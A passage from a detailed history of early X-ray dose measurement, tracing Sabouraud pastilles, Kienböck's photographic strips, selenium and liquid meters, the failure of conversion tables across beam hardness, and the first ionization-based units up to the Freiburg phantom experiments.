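Hampson also put the pastille on the patient's skin, where a change of four divisions meant the patient had received enough radiation to lose the hair. This follows from the half-distance rule, because a pastille on the skin received a quarter of the radiation it would have received at half the distance, and so changed about a quarter as much. A partly coloured pastille could be used again without bleaching, so if it started at 4, the doctor stopped at 8.

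The scale of twenty-five tints lost most of its added precision when the pastille was placed on the skin. With the pastille at half distance, each of the 16 divisions up to Tint B would represent about 6 per cent of the dose. On the skin each represented about 25 per cent, so an error of one division exceeded Corbett's margin of 20 per cent. Knox also noted that the first divisions took more radiation than the later ones, and that different people read the same shade very differently. He advised beginners to stop a little before the fourth division.

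### Errors in reading the colour

Barium platinocyanide starts to lose its new colour as soon as light reaches it, so the doctor had to compare it immediately. A late reading made the dose look too small, the opposite of the problem with Holzknecht's pastille. Corbett found that pastilles faded almost as fast under electric light as in daylight.

The colour of the light caused a larger problem. Sabouraud and Noiré's reference was paint on card, while the pastille was a layer of crystals that also fluoresced in any light containing blue. Materials this different can match under one light but not under another. Sabouraud and Noiré therefore specified daylight, but Swanson told doctors to use artificial light. Knox recommended an incandescent lamp and, a few paragraphs later, weak daylight.

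In 1913 the French doctor Théodore Nogier worked out how variations in daylight affected the dose. On rainy, foggy or winter days, and in northern countries, the light contains less blue and the pastille looks darker than it should, so the doctor stops too early and gives too little. In bright summer light, in the mountains or in hot countries, the pastille looks greener, so the doctor continues too long and gives too much.

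Nogier designed a reading aid for Bordier's pastilles to deal with this. In the same year R. Krüger of Kiel proposed reading Sabouraud's pastilles under a 50-candle electric lamp with a blue glass filter, as a constant substitute for daylight. Schmidt, the German advocate of the pastille, first supported the idea but withdrew his support in the next issue of the same journal, because he had tried such a lamp and found that pastilles already at Tint B in daylight still looked green under it. This was a reason to make a new reference colour for the lamp rather than give up on it, since a constant light does not have to resemble daylight if the doctor always reads by it.

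In a solution published in 1910, Holzknecht made the reference from the same material as the pastille. He put an unexposed half-disc under a transparent reddish-brown strip that gradually darkened along its length. The doctor placed the exposed half-disc beside it and moved both along the strip until they looked like one evenly coloured circle. Changes in the room light then affected both halves in much the same way.

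Corbett used coloured glass instead. He exposed pastilles to a dose he knew from patients to be safe, then matched their colour with combinations of standard glasses. He made one set for daylight and another for electric light. The doctor looked through a viewing box that shut out other light. Corbett thought the error in practice need never exceed 10 per cent.

He thought the printed cards needed replacing because they were not all the same. On some, Tint B indicated a dose that would only just remove hair, and on others a dose that was almost dangerous. The French manufacturer suspected that the colour on the cards darkened with age, which would lead a doctor to give too high a dose. Schmidt thought it at least as likely that the pastilles varied between deliveries.

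To measure how much pastilles varied, Shanks (1931), in *X-Ray Treatment of Ringworm of the Scalp*, picked two pale and two dark ones from batches of a well-known brand and sent half of each to Britain's National Physical Laboratory. After the same exposure, their colours ranged from 1.00 to 1.25 times Tint B. Once the laboratory had subtracted each pastille's starting colour, all four were within 10 per cent of its standard. So the pastilles responded to X-rays fairly evenly, but a doctor who looked only at the final colour could misjudge the dose. According to Corbett, reusing a bleached pastille caused a similar error of 5 to 10 per cent, because the original green never fully returned.

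Knox advised keeping pastilles at least 2 cm from the glass of the tube, since heat could discolour them before the patient had received the full dose. But Schmidt reported that they coloured more slowly in warm conditions. He also concluded that moisture had no effect, though his test was unconvincing. He left pastilles in water for 24 hours, until the green layer had come off except for a small piece in the middle, and then irradiated them. The remaining piece reached Tint B as quickly as a dry pastille.

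Even a careful reading still depended on the hardness of the rays.

### Why doctors kept using pastilles

The alternatives in an ordinary clinic were often worse. Swanson complained that published reports gave the voltage, current, exposure time and distance, but these figures were useful only to the person who owned the apparatus. The pastille responded to the rays from the tube, so it could reveal a change that the electrical settings did not. It was also simple to use, and a doctor could buy the same Tint B as his colleagues elsewhere, even if the cards did not match perfectly.

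Graham succeeded in 9 of 19 ringworm treatments before he used pastilles, and in all 15 with them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because he was still learning the technique on the earlier patients. But his explanation for the failures is believable. He had been so afraid of causing permanent baldness that he gave too small a dose. With the pastille, he could see when it was safe to continue.

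Pastilles were unusually well suited to treating ringworm, because each treatment needed roughly the same dose from a similar tube and there was some room for error in either direction. A single reference colour was therefore enough, although it would have been a poor guide to the dose inside a tumour.

In 1931 Shanks still called the pastille the "sheet-anchor" of the treatment. The ionization instruments he knew were too delicate and weather-sensitive for this work, though he expected them to replace pastilles eventually. He used British pastilles made by Leonard Levy, a researcher on fluorescent materials. The Science Museum Group's *Dr Leonard Levy's Pastilles Radiometer* dates a surviving set to between 1910 and 1930. Shanks misread the colours by 10 to 15 per cent even with a viewing box like the one Corbett had used.

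Of Shanks's 2,196 recorded results, 1,836, or about 84 per cent, were normal. Another 207 children lost too little hair, 59 showed signs of overexposure, and most of the rest had skin infections. Shanks aimed for four-fifths of Tint B because he could deal with leftover hair but could not restore hair that failed to grow back. He also checked the pastille against the electrical settings and began with low doses whenever he changed a tube, so the good results were not due to the pastille alone.

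Ten of the 59 overexposed children lost hair permanently. All ten were treated within two months of each other with the same worn-out tube, whose glass was partly coated with metal from the target. The rays that reached the pastille and the centre of each treated area were probably weakened by the thickest part of the coating, while those that reached the edges passed through cleaner glass. Shanks had gradually lengthened the exposures as the tube aged, so the edges received too much. He had also placed the tube farther away than in Adamson's method, which increased the dose where the areas overlapped. The pastille had shown the usual colour, but the children were left with a band of thin or missing hair around the head.

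Doctors judged these treatments by whether healthy hair grew back, but some of the harm took far longer to appear. In *Skin Cancer after X-Ray Treatment for Scalp Ringworm*, Shore, Moseson and colleagues later counted 328 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, in people treated with X-rays for ringworm as children. The risk was highest in those irradiated youngest and showed no sign of falling with time.

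## Photographic strips, hardness and conversion between scales

A pastille faded after use and left no record of the dose. From 1905 doctors could use strips of photographic paper, which kept their tone after development. Kienböck presented this method at the first German X-ray congress in May and described it in full in *Fortschritte auf dem Gebiete der Röntgenstrahlen* (1905). The same volume contained an article on X-ray injuries and their legal consequences. In his preface to Christen's *Messung und Dosierung der Röntgenstrahlen* (1913), the Hamburg doctor Albers-Schönberg wrote that the lack of a reliable way to measure dose was repeatedly the central issue in lawsuits over such injuries. He wanted a method whose results others could reproduce, partly so that doctors could defend themselves after a burn.

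### Kienböck's quantimeter

Photographic paper is coated with gelatine containing silver salts, in this case silver chloride and silver bromide. A developing solution turns the salts into black metallic silver where radiation has struck them, so a larger exposure gives a darker grey. Berger and Horn, of the Erlangen manufacturer Reiniger, Gebbert & Schall, devised this paper, and Kienböck adapted it for treatment. It had to be much less sensitive than an ordinary photographic plate to register the large doses used on patients.

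The doctor wrapped a strip in black paper and laid it on the skin under treatment. After the session he developed it in the dark for exactly one minute at 18 °C, fixed it, and compared it with a scale of greys from ¼ to 15. Kienböck named the unit x after the X-rays and set it at half of H, the unit Holzknecht had named with his own initial. Thus 10 x equalled 5 H, or Tint B.

The makers produced the greys on the scale by exposing paper to an incandescent lamp for graded times, and Kienböck assumed that the paper darkened in almost the same way under X-rays. If it did not, the scale could be right at 2 x and wrong at 10 x. He later added that the scale applied mainly to medium-soft rays that delivered 10 x in 20 minutes.

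Dark strips were also harder to read than pale ones. Holzknecht had found that a photographic plate darkens in equal steps when the energy rises as 1, 4, 9, 16. By that rule, going from 9 x to 16 x adds only as much darkening as going from 1 x to 4 x. A full treatment dose was therefore in the part of the scale where neighbouring greys looked most alike.

Development caused larger errors. Friedrich Kirstein, a doctor, exposed strips identically and varied only the temperature of the developer. The strips showed 3 to 4 x at 12 °C, 5 x at 18 °C and more than 10 x at 27 °C, so a warm darkroom could double the apparent dose. The factory also had to specify the dilution of developer for each delivery of paper.

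The only drawback Gleßmer-Junike found Kienböck admitting in print was that the doctor learned the dose only after giving it, unless he interrupted the session to develop a strip. But the doctor could keep the strip, and Google Arts & Culture shows a surviving set exposed to soft, medium and hard rays, for different times and at different depths.

Kienböck estimated the dose below the skin by covering half the strip with 1 mm of aluminium. Perthes had found that this weakened the rays about as much as 1 cm of water or muscle. The bare half gave the dose at the surface, and the covered half roughly the dose 1 cm down. The ratio of the two doses also indicated the hardness of the rays. If the bare half read 10 x, a reading of 3 x under the aluminium meant very soft rays and 6 x meant hard ones.

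### Liquids, selenium and tube current

Freund had already tried a liquid in 1904, a solution of iodoform, an antiseptic that contains iodine, in chloroform. X-rays released the iodine and turned the yellowish solution purple-red. The doctor compared its colour with solutions of known strength to express the dose in milligrams of iodine. Freund's minimum treatment dose released 0.59 mg in 5 cubic centimetres.

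This was one of the few early units not based on a skin reaction. But doctors had to prepare the solution themselves in the dark before each session. In 1923 the physicist Glocker and his co-workers found a more basic fault. The X-rays only started the reaction, which then continued without them and produced most of the iodine.

Schwarz's liquid, introduced in 1907, was a clear solution of ammonium oxalate and mercuric chloride. X-rays made it cloudy by producing calomel, an insoluble mercury compound. The doctor placed a small tube of the liquid halfway between the skin and the target, interrupted the treatment every five minutes, and compared the cloudiness with a set of standards. Schwarz later conceded that judging cloudiness by eye involved considerable error. He and his colleague Hugo Sirk built an instrument to measure the light that the calomel particles reflected, but the war probably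 prevented them from publishing the full description they had announced.

Robert Fürstenau's Intensimeter, patented in 1913, used selenium, whose electrical resistance falls under X-rays. A cable ran from the selenium cell to a dial marked in F per minute, where F stood for Fürstenau. Before treatment, the doctor put the cell at the same distance from the tube as the patient's skin would be and used the reading to calculate the exposure time.

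This was much quicker than developing a strip, but the selenium cells were unstable. Their resistance depended on temperature, moisture and earlier exposures, and in some cells it rose to several times its original value within weeks. Robert Mayer found that each further 600 F-seconds of exposure multiplied the error from fatigue, caused by repeated use, by about 1.2, so he thought doctors could simply correct for it. But they would have had to record every exposure, and the correction did not cover the other causes of drift.

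Some doctors measured the current through the X-ray tube instead of measuring the rays. In 1904 Gaiffe, in Paris, built a milliammeter for this purpose and showed that, at a fixed hardness, the tube's output was proportional to the current, so doubling the current halved the exposure time needed. Walter, the Hamburg physicist, recommended stating doses in milliampere-minutes, with a separate figure for each hardness. This was an advantage over most other methods of the time, which ignored hardness.

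A number of milliampere-minutes meant little by itself. In Walter's later tables, the amount needed for Tint B ranged from about 1 to almost 200, depending on the hardness, the distance and the thickness of the tube's glass. The Dutch radiologist Wertheim-Salomonson objected that the output also depended on how often the coil's interrupter broke the current and on the shape of the current pulses. He accepted the method only for a single apparatus that always ran nearly the same way.

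Alban Köhler, a doctor in Wiesbaden, had a thermometer built into the tube. He noted how much the temperature rose between the fifth and tenth minutes and looked up the total exposure time in a table. A rise of 5 °C meant 45 minutes, and a rise of 10 °C meant 16½ minutes. Köhler had worked out these times on his own skin and on patients, and he believed they held for tubes of different hardness. Christen later restricted the table to a certain range of hardness.

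### The published conversions

Christen compared the many ways of measuring X-rays to the many treatments for a stubborn disease, because the more there are, the less satisfactory each one is likely to be. Doctors who wanted to use another clinic's results had to convert them. This table combines equivalents that Gleßmer-Junike collected from the original publications. Where a source gave only H, the last column uses Kienböck's rule that 1 H equals 2 x.

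| Scale | Reading | In H | In x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabouraud and Noiré | Tint B | 5 | 10 |
| Bordier | 0 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Bordier | I | 5 | 10 |
| Bordier | II | 7 | 14 |
| Bordier | III | 13 | 26 |
| Bordier | IV | 22 | 44 |
| Guilleminot | 1 M | 1/125 | 0.016 |
| Schwarz, 1907 | 1 kalom | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fürstenau, soft rays | 60 F | 5 | 10 |

Guilleminot, a French doctor, based his unit, the M, on fluorescence. In 1907 he compared the glow that X-rays produced on a barium platinocyanide screen with the glow from a fixed amount of radium. By his conversion, Tint B would be 625 M.

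Nearly everything in the table depends on H, which was a poor choice for a common unit because Holzknecht had defined it loosely and changed his instrument more than once. Schwarz, for example, equated the kalom with 1.5 H in 1907 but with only ¾ H in 1912, when he was using a newer scale that Holzknecht had made for Sabouraud's pastilles. By then he also defined the kalom as a third of the dose that removes scalp hair, which makes that dose 2.25 H, less than half the 5 H in the table.

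Even with a single tube, the H readings did not rise steadily with exposure. In 1905 Walter ran a tube at constant hardness and current and measured the dose with Holzknecht's pastille. He read 3.5 H after 8 minutes, so 16 minutes should have given 7 H, but he recorded "5–8".

### Where the conversions failed

Schmidt compared pastilles with Kienböck's strips and found that the two hardly ever agreed. When the pastille reached Tint B, the strip should have shown 10 x. It usually showed much more, and he listed readings of 20, 30 and 50 x.

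Schmidt concluded that the photographic method was unreliable. Kirstein's experiment makes this plausible, since poor control of the developer could easily double a reading. But cold developer lowers readings as readily as warm developer raises them, and nearly all of Schmidt's readings were too high, so something else probably biased them upward.

Other evidence suggested that the conversion depended on the hardness of the rays. Max Immelmann and Johannes Schütze, who described Fürstenau's selenium meter in 1914, equated a full dose of 5 H with 10 x for soft rays but 25 x for hard, filtered rays. Kienböck's maximum dose rose to between 40 and 60 x after filters came into use, which fits the same pattern. This was roughly three to four times the darkest grey on his original scale. Sabouraud and Noiré had never stated the hardness at which Tint B equalled 5 H, so a doctor could not tell when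 their conversion applied.

### Christen's explanation

Christen thought the trouble began with the phrase "amount of rays", which everyone understood differently and nobody could define. He proposed reasoning from energy instead. He credited Kienböck with insisting that only absorbed rays can have an effect, and described an accident from Kienböck's early practice.

In the winter of 1899–1900 Kienböck used a tube that he could not regulate, and it gradually hardened. By 17 March some patients had received 80 or more sessions, yet their skin reactions were fading. A spark then pierced the glass, and the next day he switched to a new, adjustable tube that gave intense, medium-soft rays. Within two weeks all the patients had inflamed skin, and he stopped too late to prevent raw wounds.

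The accident clearly shows that the number of sessions was a useless measure of dose. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because by the end the old tube was giving off electrical discharges and almost no X-rays, so the patients' skin would have recovered whether those rays were hard or soft.

Christen's argument from energy did not depend on such cases. In an article on the Sabouraud pastille he stated a rule for any thin layer, whether skin, pastille or photographic emulsion:

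effect ∝ *E* / *h*,

where *E* is the energy that reaches each square centimetre and *h* is the half-value layer of the beam in that particular material.

The rule follows from the formula for the half-value layer. A layer of thickness *d* removes the fraction 1 − (1/2)^(*d*/*h*) of the beam. If *d* is much smaller than *h*, this is about 0.69 × *d*/*h*. Doubling the half-value layer therefore halves the energy that the layer absorbs, even though the same energy arrives. (This assumes a beam of uniform hardness, and it counts all the energy removed from the beam as absorbed in the layer.)

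Now put a pastille and a photographic strip in the same beam. Both receive radiation from the same source, so *E* cancels when one effect is divided by the other:

strip effect ÷ pastille effect ∝ *h*(pastille) / *h*(strip).

A conversion factor between the two stays fixed only if both half-value layers change in the same proportion as the beam hardens. The example below uses invented half-value layers for the pastille and the emulsion. For skin, it uses the two beams from earlier, with half-value layers of 0.6 and 1.5 cm of water. It sets both the incident energy and the effect on skin to 1 for the soft beam at Tint B.

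| | Soft beam | Hard beam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-value layer in pastille | 0.1 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Half-value layer in emulsion | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| Half-value layer in skin | 6 mm | 15 mm |
| Incident energy needed for Tint B | 1 | 2 |
| Strip reading at Tint B | 10 x | 20 x |
| Effect on skin at Tint B | 1 | 0.8 |

The pastille absorbs half as large a share of the hard beam as of the soft one, so the hard beam must deliver twice as much energy to produce Tint B. The emulsion absorbs the same share of both beams, so its reading at that point doubles from 10 x to 20 x. Skin absorbs two-fifths as large a share of the hard beam, so a doctor who stopped at Tint B would give four-fifths of the intended effect, even with twice the energy. If he relied on the table and stopped at 10 x, he would give two-fifths. He would have to continue to 25 x to reach the full effect.

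Most materials absorb less as X-rays become harder, but Charles Barkla and his co-workers found that the silver and bromine in photographic paper each begin to absorb more strongly once the rays reach a certain hardness. Christen reported in 1915 that silver's absorption relative to aluminium's increased eightfold as the rays became harder. He expected silver-based meters to read far too high with very hard rays and wanted doctors to stop using the quantimeter for deep treatment, but few practitioners were put off.

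Benoist's hardness gauge had used the same effect for years. As described by Kemerink and colleagues, it compared a silver foil 0.11 mm thick with aluminium steps from 1 to 12 mm. The gauge could measure hardness because the step that matched the silver changed with the hardness of the rays. Kienböck's rule that 1 mm of aluminium equals 1 cm of tissue had the weakness of assuming a fixed equivalence between materials. Perthes had tested it only with the rays available to him in 1904, and by 1915 Christen considered it useless for hard rays.

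The old instruments were still useful under Christen's rule. A clinic that always used the same tube voltage and filter could work out its own conversion between strips and pastilles and rely on it. Christen accepted the pastille as a measure of incident energy if the voltage and filter stayed the same. The conversion table failed when doctors used it for beams of different hardness, and its entries seldom included the hardness for which they were valid.

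### The wartime commission

During the First World War the German Roentgen Society set up a special commission to compare dose meters. Gleßmer-Junike considers the effort bound to fail because the different methods were not based on a shared understanding of "dose".

Many doctors still used "dose" to mean the radiation reaching the skin, while Christen used it to mean the energy absorbed in tissue. The physicist Gustav Grossmann defined dose in 1914–15 as the energy retained in each cubic centimetre, but in the same passage he called it the energy "administered". Fürstenau's meter was supposed to show the energy arriving at each square centimetre per minute. If two instruments gave different readings for a hard beam, the commission had no agreed quantity for deciding which was wrong.

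Schmidt had observed that hard rays produced a weaker skin reaction at Tint B. In 1920 the physicist Walter Friedrich reported that harder rays gave the body a greater dose at the same tint. Both statements could be true if the two men meant different things by dose. In the example above, the hard beam brings twice the energy to the skin at Tint B but has only 0.8 times the effect.

The names for the methods also caused confusion. In 1905 Walter called pastilles and photographic strips "direct" methods because they responded to the rays themselves, and called readings of tube current "indirect". In 1912 Christen reversed this, arguing that inferring an effect on the body from an effect on a pastille was indirect. When others pointed out the contradiction, he proposed dropping both words.

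Christen also suggested a way to define hardness to the society's committee on radiation measurement, which did not require first agreeing on a unit of dose. The user would take one reading with the detector on top of a large block of material and another with a second block covering the detector. The ratio of the two readings would be the measure of hardness. Christen did not specify the detector, but a silver strip and a pastille could give different ratios for the same beam because the covering block removes the softest rays. The society adopted a unit of dose only in 1924, after ionization had become the usual basis for measurement.

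## Units based on the ionization of air, 1896 to 1918

Air is a much better match for flesh than the heavy elements in pastilles and photographic strips. Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, and soft tissue is mostly hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, all light elements. According to *A röntgen egységgel kapcsolatos elvi és mérési kérdésekről*, a Hungarian review of 1955, a gram of air and a gram of soft tissue therefore absorb nearly the same energy over a wide range of hardness. (Bone absorbs more because of its calcium and phosphorus.) The first people to propose units based on air did not have this explanation and mainly wanted a unit that fitted the existing system of physical measurement.

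### How an ionization chamber works

In 1896 Perrin sent a narrow beam of X-rays through the air between two flat metal plates. He kept the beam off both plates because metal struck by X-rays causes extra ionization nearby. He connected one plate to the needle of an electrometer, which is an electroscope with a scale. Mould traces the principle of the free-air chamber, later the standard instrument for X-ray measurement, to this experiment.

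X-rays crossing the air between the plates free some fast electrons, which knock more electrons off molecules along their path. Most of the loose electrons soon attach to other molecules. The air then contains equal numbers of positive and negative ions. A voltage between the plates makes the positive ions drift towards one plate and the negative ions towards the other.

Some ions never reach the plates, because a positive and a negative ion that meet on the way can neutralise each other. Fewer are lost this way when the ions move faster. In a field of 1 volt per centimetre, a typical small ion in air travels about 1.5 cm per second. If the plates are 2 cm apart, it may take more than a second to cross with 2 volts between them, but little more than a hundredth of a second with 200 volts.

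As the voltage between the plates rises, the current grows and then levels off at the saturation current, when nearly all the ions reach a plate. The current then depends on how many ions the rays produce and hardly at all on the exact voltage. At very high voltages the current rises again, because the moving charges produce new ions, as they do in a gas tube. A strong beam needs a higher voltage for saturation than a weak one, because doubling the number of ions of each sign in the gap quadruples the chances for opposite ions to meet.

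The French physicist Paul Langevin found a way to allow for the lost ions. He measured the charge that reached a plate after a single burst of X-rays, repeated the measurement with a different electric field, and calculated from the two results how much charge an infinitely strong field would have collected.

To take a reading, the user can charge one plate, disconnect the battery and watch the needle fall back as ions neutralise the charge. If the plate and electrometer together have the electrical capacity *C*, and their voltage falls by *U*, the ions have carried across a charge of *C* × *U*. For a volume *V* of irradiated air,

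charge per cubic centimetre = *C* × *U* / *V*.

All three quantities on the right can be measured without irradiating anyone's skin. But if the voltage falls too low to keep the chamber saturated, the reading will be too low.

An ion usually carries one elementary charge, about 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰ e.s.u., so even a charge as small as 1 e.s.u. corresponds to about 2.08 × 10⁹ ions of one sign. A cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules. If X-rays release 1 e.s.u. in it, they have ionized only about one molecule in 13 billion.

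### A decade in the physics laboratory

J. J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford showed in the same year that the charge was in the air. They blew air that had been exposed to X-rays through a tube, past a wire at high voltage, and into an insulated metal vessel. An electrometer connected to the vessel registered a charge. The wire had presumably pulled out ions of one sign, leaving the air with a surplus of the other.

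Physicists went on using such arrangements, but for more than ten years doctors hardly did, partly because the equipment had a reputation for being complicated and partly because the usual reading was no easier to share than a doctor's own pastille scale. Physicists usually timed the needle as it crossed a certain part of the scale, and this time depended on the capacity of the electrometer and the size of the chamber as well as on the rays. The reading also gave only the strength of the beam at that moment. If the gas tube drifted, a doctor would have had to repeat the measurement throughout the session, whereas a pastille added up the exposure by itself.

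Joseph Belot seems to have been the first to propose an ionization unit for X-ray treatment, in 1906. He suggested adapting the apparatus that Marie and Pierre Curie had used to measure the radiation from radium. He wrote that this would have the advantage of providing a unit, which he called X, based on the centimetre-gram-second system. The e.s.u. belonged to the same system, so a dose would have been tied to the same basic units as a force or a charge. But Belot specified neither an amount of charge nor a volume of air, so nobody could have calibrated an instrument in X.

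### Villard's counter

Villard, who had noticed the discoloration of barium platinocyanide in 1898, supplied the missing definition in 1908, along with an instrument he called a *compteur de quantité*, or quantity counter.

The counter was a metal box with an electrode inside, connected to the pointer of an electrometer. X-rays entered through a window covered with thin conducting foil. As they ionized the air, the voltage of the electrode and pointer moved closer to that of the box, and the pointer swung. The pointer swung repeatedly, and a clockwork mechanism recorded the number of swings in a given time. Villard argued that each swing stood for the same amount of radiation, which depended only on the electrical capacity of the system and the dimensions of the box. This follows from the formula above, provided the voltage stayed high enough for saturation throughout the swing.

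He marked the scale in Holzknecht's H, the unit doctors knew. But in the same paper he proposed a unit he considered more rational and logical, defined as the quantity of X-rays that releases 1 e.s.u. per cubic centimetre of air at normal temperature and pressure.

Anyone with a chamber of known volume and an electrometer of known capacity could in principle reproduce this unit, without using Villard's box or judging how skin looked three weeks later. Villard gave no figures for "normal" in the definition, but physicists usually meant 0 °C and 760 mm of mercury. He also did not require saturation or explain what to do about electrons from the chamber walls.

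Villard wrote the definition of this unit himself, in an article in the French journal *Archives d'électricité médicale*, and Mould also credits him with it. Reference works sometimes state that the American Roentgen Ray Society defined the unit in 1908. The mistake may come from a similar unit that the physicist William Duane presented to the society six years later.

No company manufactured Villard's counter, and other researchers rarely mentioned it. Doctors at the time could buy a pocket-sized book of pastilles, so a better definition was of little use to them without an instrument.

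### Szilard counts ions

The next ionization instrument, the Iontoquantimeter, did reach the market. It was designed by Béla Szilard, a Hungarian who worked in Paris and Madrid (not Leo Szilard, the Manhattan Project physicist), and Seitz and Wintz later modified it for their skin experiments. It was on sale in Germany in 1913, when Christen listed it as a new instrument in the appendix to his book. The Hungarian review dates it to 1914 and calls it the first ionization dose meter, but Villard had described his counter in 1908.

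Szilard separated the receiver, which was exposed to the rays, from the electrometer that the doctor read. The receiver was a metal cylinder with very thick walls and a thin aluminium window on one side. It contained one cubic centimetre of air and had a rod-shaped electrode in the middle. A flexible cable, insulated with soft rubber and sheathed in metal, connected it to the electrometer, which had a spring-mounted pointer. The ions released in the receiver gradually discharged the system, and the pointer showed the total so far. A doctor could therefore follow the dose during treatment, which was impossible with a photographic strip, and did not have to judge colours.

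The scale could be marked in volts, but Szilard preferred to count ions. His basic unit was the radiation energy that produces one ion in air under normal conditions. This was far too small, so he first multiplied it by a million to get the "megaion", and later by another million to get the "megamegaion", or 10¹² ions.

An electrometer cannot count ions, however. It measures charge, and the user has to divide by the charge of a single ion. Szilard took this to be 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ e.s.u., so

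10¹² ions × 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ e.s.u. = 340 e.s.u.

With the modern value, the same number of ions carries

10¹² ions × 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰ e.s.u. = 480 e.s.u.,

which is 41 per cent more. Suppose the chamber releases 340 e.s.u. By Szilard's figures the dose is 1 megamegaion, but by the modern ones it is only 0.71. The rays and the electrometer reading are the same in both cases. Makers would have had to re-mark their scales whenever physicists improved the constant, or else give up the definition and keep the old marks. By 1913 Robert Millikan's experiments with charged oil drops had already given about 4.77 × 10⁻¹⁰ e.s.u., so Szilard's conversion was out of date when he published it in German in 1915. Villard's unit avoided the problem because it stopped at the charge.

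Szilard also gave 340 e.s.u. as 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ ampere. The ampere is a unit of current, and the number is correct only in ampere-seconds, a unit of charge.

More fundamentally, the definition did not specify a volume of air. Twice as much air in the same beam yields twice as many ions, so a count is of little use without the size of the chamber. The omission did not matter for Szilard's own receiver, which held exactly one cubic centimetre. One megamegaion (480 e.s.u.) per cubic centimetre of free air corresponds to a dose of about 4.6 Gy in soft tissue. This lies between the thresholds for temporary hair loss and for the main reddening, so the megamegaion was a convenient size for treatment. The receiver's metal walls probably released extra electrons, in which case the instrument would have shown one megamegaion at a smaller dose.

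The megamegaion did not come into wide use. Several authors mentioned the instrument, but they did not publish practical reports and comparisons as doctors did for the Sabouraud pastille. Even Seitz and Wintz, who relied on a version of it, stated their results in divisions of their own scale.

### Christen's parabolic absorber

During the war, Christen worked on an ionization instrument for Reiniger, Gebbert & Schall, still concerned with the effect of hardness. By his rule for thin layers, the ionization in a small chamber is proportional to *E*/*h*, where *E* is the incident energy and *h* is now the half-value layer in air. Harder rays have a larger *h*, so they produce less ionization for the same incident energy. To measure *E*, he had to compensate for *h*.

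Christen's solution, the Integral-Iontometer, had an absorbing body on top of a cylindrical chamber. Harder rays pass through an absorber more easily, so more of them would reach the air and make up for their weaker effect there. Christen pointed out that the two changes do not cancel automatically, so he shaped the hollow in the absorber as a paraboloid.

The mathematics is neat. The thickness of such a body changes with the square of the distance from its axis. Suppose it increases from zero at the centre to *T* at the edge. Every thickness in between then covers an equal share of the chamber's area, and the average fraction of the beam that gets through is

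(*h*ₐ / 0.69*T*) × [1 − (1/2)^(*T*/*h*ₐ)],

where *h*ₐ is the half-value layer in the absorber. If *T* is at least five times *h*ₐ, the expression in square brackets is nearly 1. The fraction is then almost proportional to *h*ₐ, and the ionization is proportional to

*E* × *h*ₐ / *h*.

The two half-value layers cancel if they always change in the same proportion. The cancellation holds separately for each part of a mixed beam, so the beam does not have to be uniform.

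Christen stated this condition himself but did not name a material that met it. The same condition had ruined the conversions between pastilles and strips. The instrument attracted almost no attention, probably because of the war.

### Two more definitions of the unit

Duane had worked in Paris from 1907 to 1913, so he probably knew Villard's proposal. In a 1914 lecture to the American Roentgen Ray Society in Cleveland, he described measurements with an ionization chamber and a galvanometer, which measures current. His unit, E, was an ionization current of one electrostatic unit per cubic centimetre of air. He required that the rays not strike the electrodes and that the air absorb all the secondary radiation from its own molecules. These conditions appear in a 1922 article, and he may have added them after the Cleveland lecture.

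Because E was a current, it measured the strength of a beam, not the total amount of radiation. A beam of 1 E releases 1 e.s.u. per cubic centimetre every second, so a patient exposed to it for a minute receives 60 of Villard's units, if the air is at the same temperature and pressure.

In Freiburg, the gynaecologist Bernhard Krönig and the physicist Walter Friedrich returned to measuring a total amount of ionization. Friedrich had earlier worked with Max von Laue on the experiments that demonstrated X-ray interference. Krönig and Friedrich's book, *Physikalische und biologische Grundlagen der Strahlentherapie*, was delayed by the war and appeared in 1918, after Krönig had died. They considered the megamegaion but rejected it because they did not want to add another name when there were already enough units.

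They defined the unit of dose as the amount of radiation that, by ionizing 1 cubic centimetre of air, transports 1 e.s.u. at saturation current. They wrote it as a small Gothic *e*, the symbol for electric charge in Kohlrausch's standard physics textbook. For readers who were not physicists, they described the e.s.u. as the charge that raises a conductor with a capacity of 1 cm to 300 volts. (In electrostatic units, capacity is a length. A metal ball with a radius of 1 cm, far from other objects, has a capacity of 1 cm.)

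The table compares what the five definitions specified.

| Unit | Charge | Volume of air | Temperature and pressure | Saturation | Rays kept off electrodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belot, X | Not given | Not given | Not given | No | No |
| Villard | 1 e.s.u. | 1 cm³ | "Normal" | No | No |
| Szilard, megamegaion | 10¹² ions | Not given | "Normal" | No | No |
| Duane, E | 1 e.s.u. per second | 1 cm³ | Not given | No | Yes |
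| Krönig and Friedrich, *e* | 1 e.s.u. | 1 cm³ | Not given | Yes | No |

Together, Villard, Duane and the Freiburg pair had stated all the main conditions of the 1928 international unit, but none had put them all in one definition.

### The Freiburg experiments

Krönig and Friedrich wanted to know the dose inside the body as well as on the skin. They used an ionization chamber under water in a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient's body, instead of half-covered photographic strips like Kienböck's.

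Their phantom was a cylindrical tank of sheet zinc, 35 cm across and 25 cm high, usually filled with water to a height of 20 cm. The chamber entered from the side on a slide that moved up and down, so the user could set it at any depth from the surface to 10 cm. A scale showed the depth, and a catch clicked at every centimetre. A brass tube and a glass tube connected the chamber to the electrometer.

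Unlike the half-value formula, such a measurement includes the spreading of the beam and the radiation that the surrounding water scatters into the chamber. The amount of scattering depends on the width of the tank. In 1914 Kienböck had recommended a glass trough of only 10 by 10 cm, filled to a depth of 10 cm. The reading in a vessel that small is too low, because rays that a larger body would scatter back towards the chamber escape through the sides. The Freiburg tank had nearly ten times the surface area. Christen described a way to test whether a phantom was large enough, which was to start with a very large one and remove pieces from the outside until the reading noticeably dropped.

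Even a large tank of water lacks a patient's lungs, bones and irregular outline. The doctor Lothar Heidenhain wrote in 1920 that phantom measurements were only estimates, though he did not consider this a serious fault.

Krönig and Friedrich also examined the chamber. They began with a commercial Iontoquantimeter from Reiniger, Gebbert & Schall, which shared little with Szilard's except the name. Its box-shaped chamber held one cubic centimetre of air behind layers of brass, lead and a silvery metal, with a window of aluminium foil. They considered the use of these metals a serious design error, because heavy metals give off secondary radiation that adds to the ionization.

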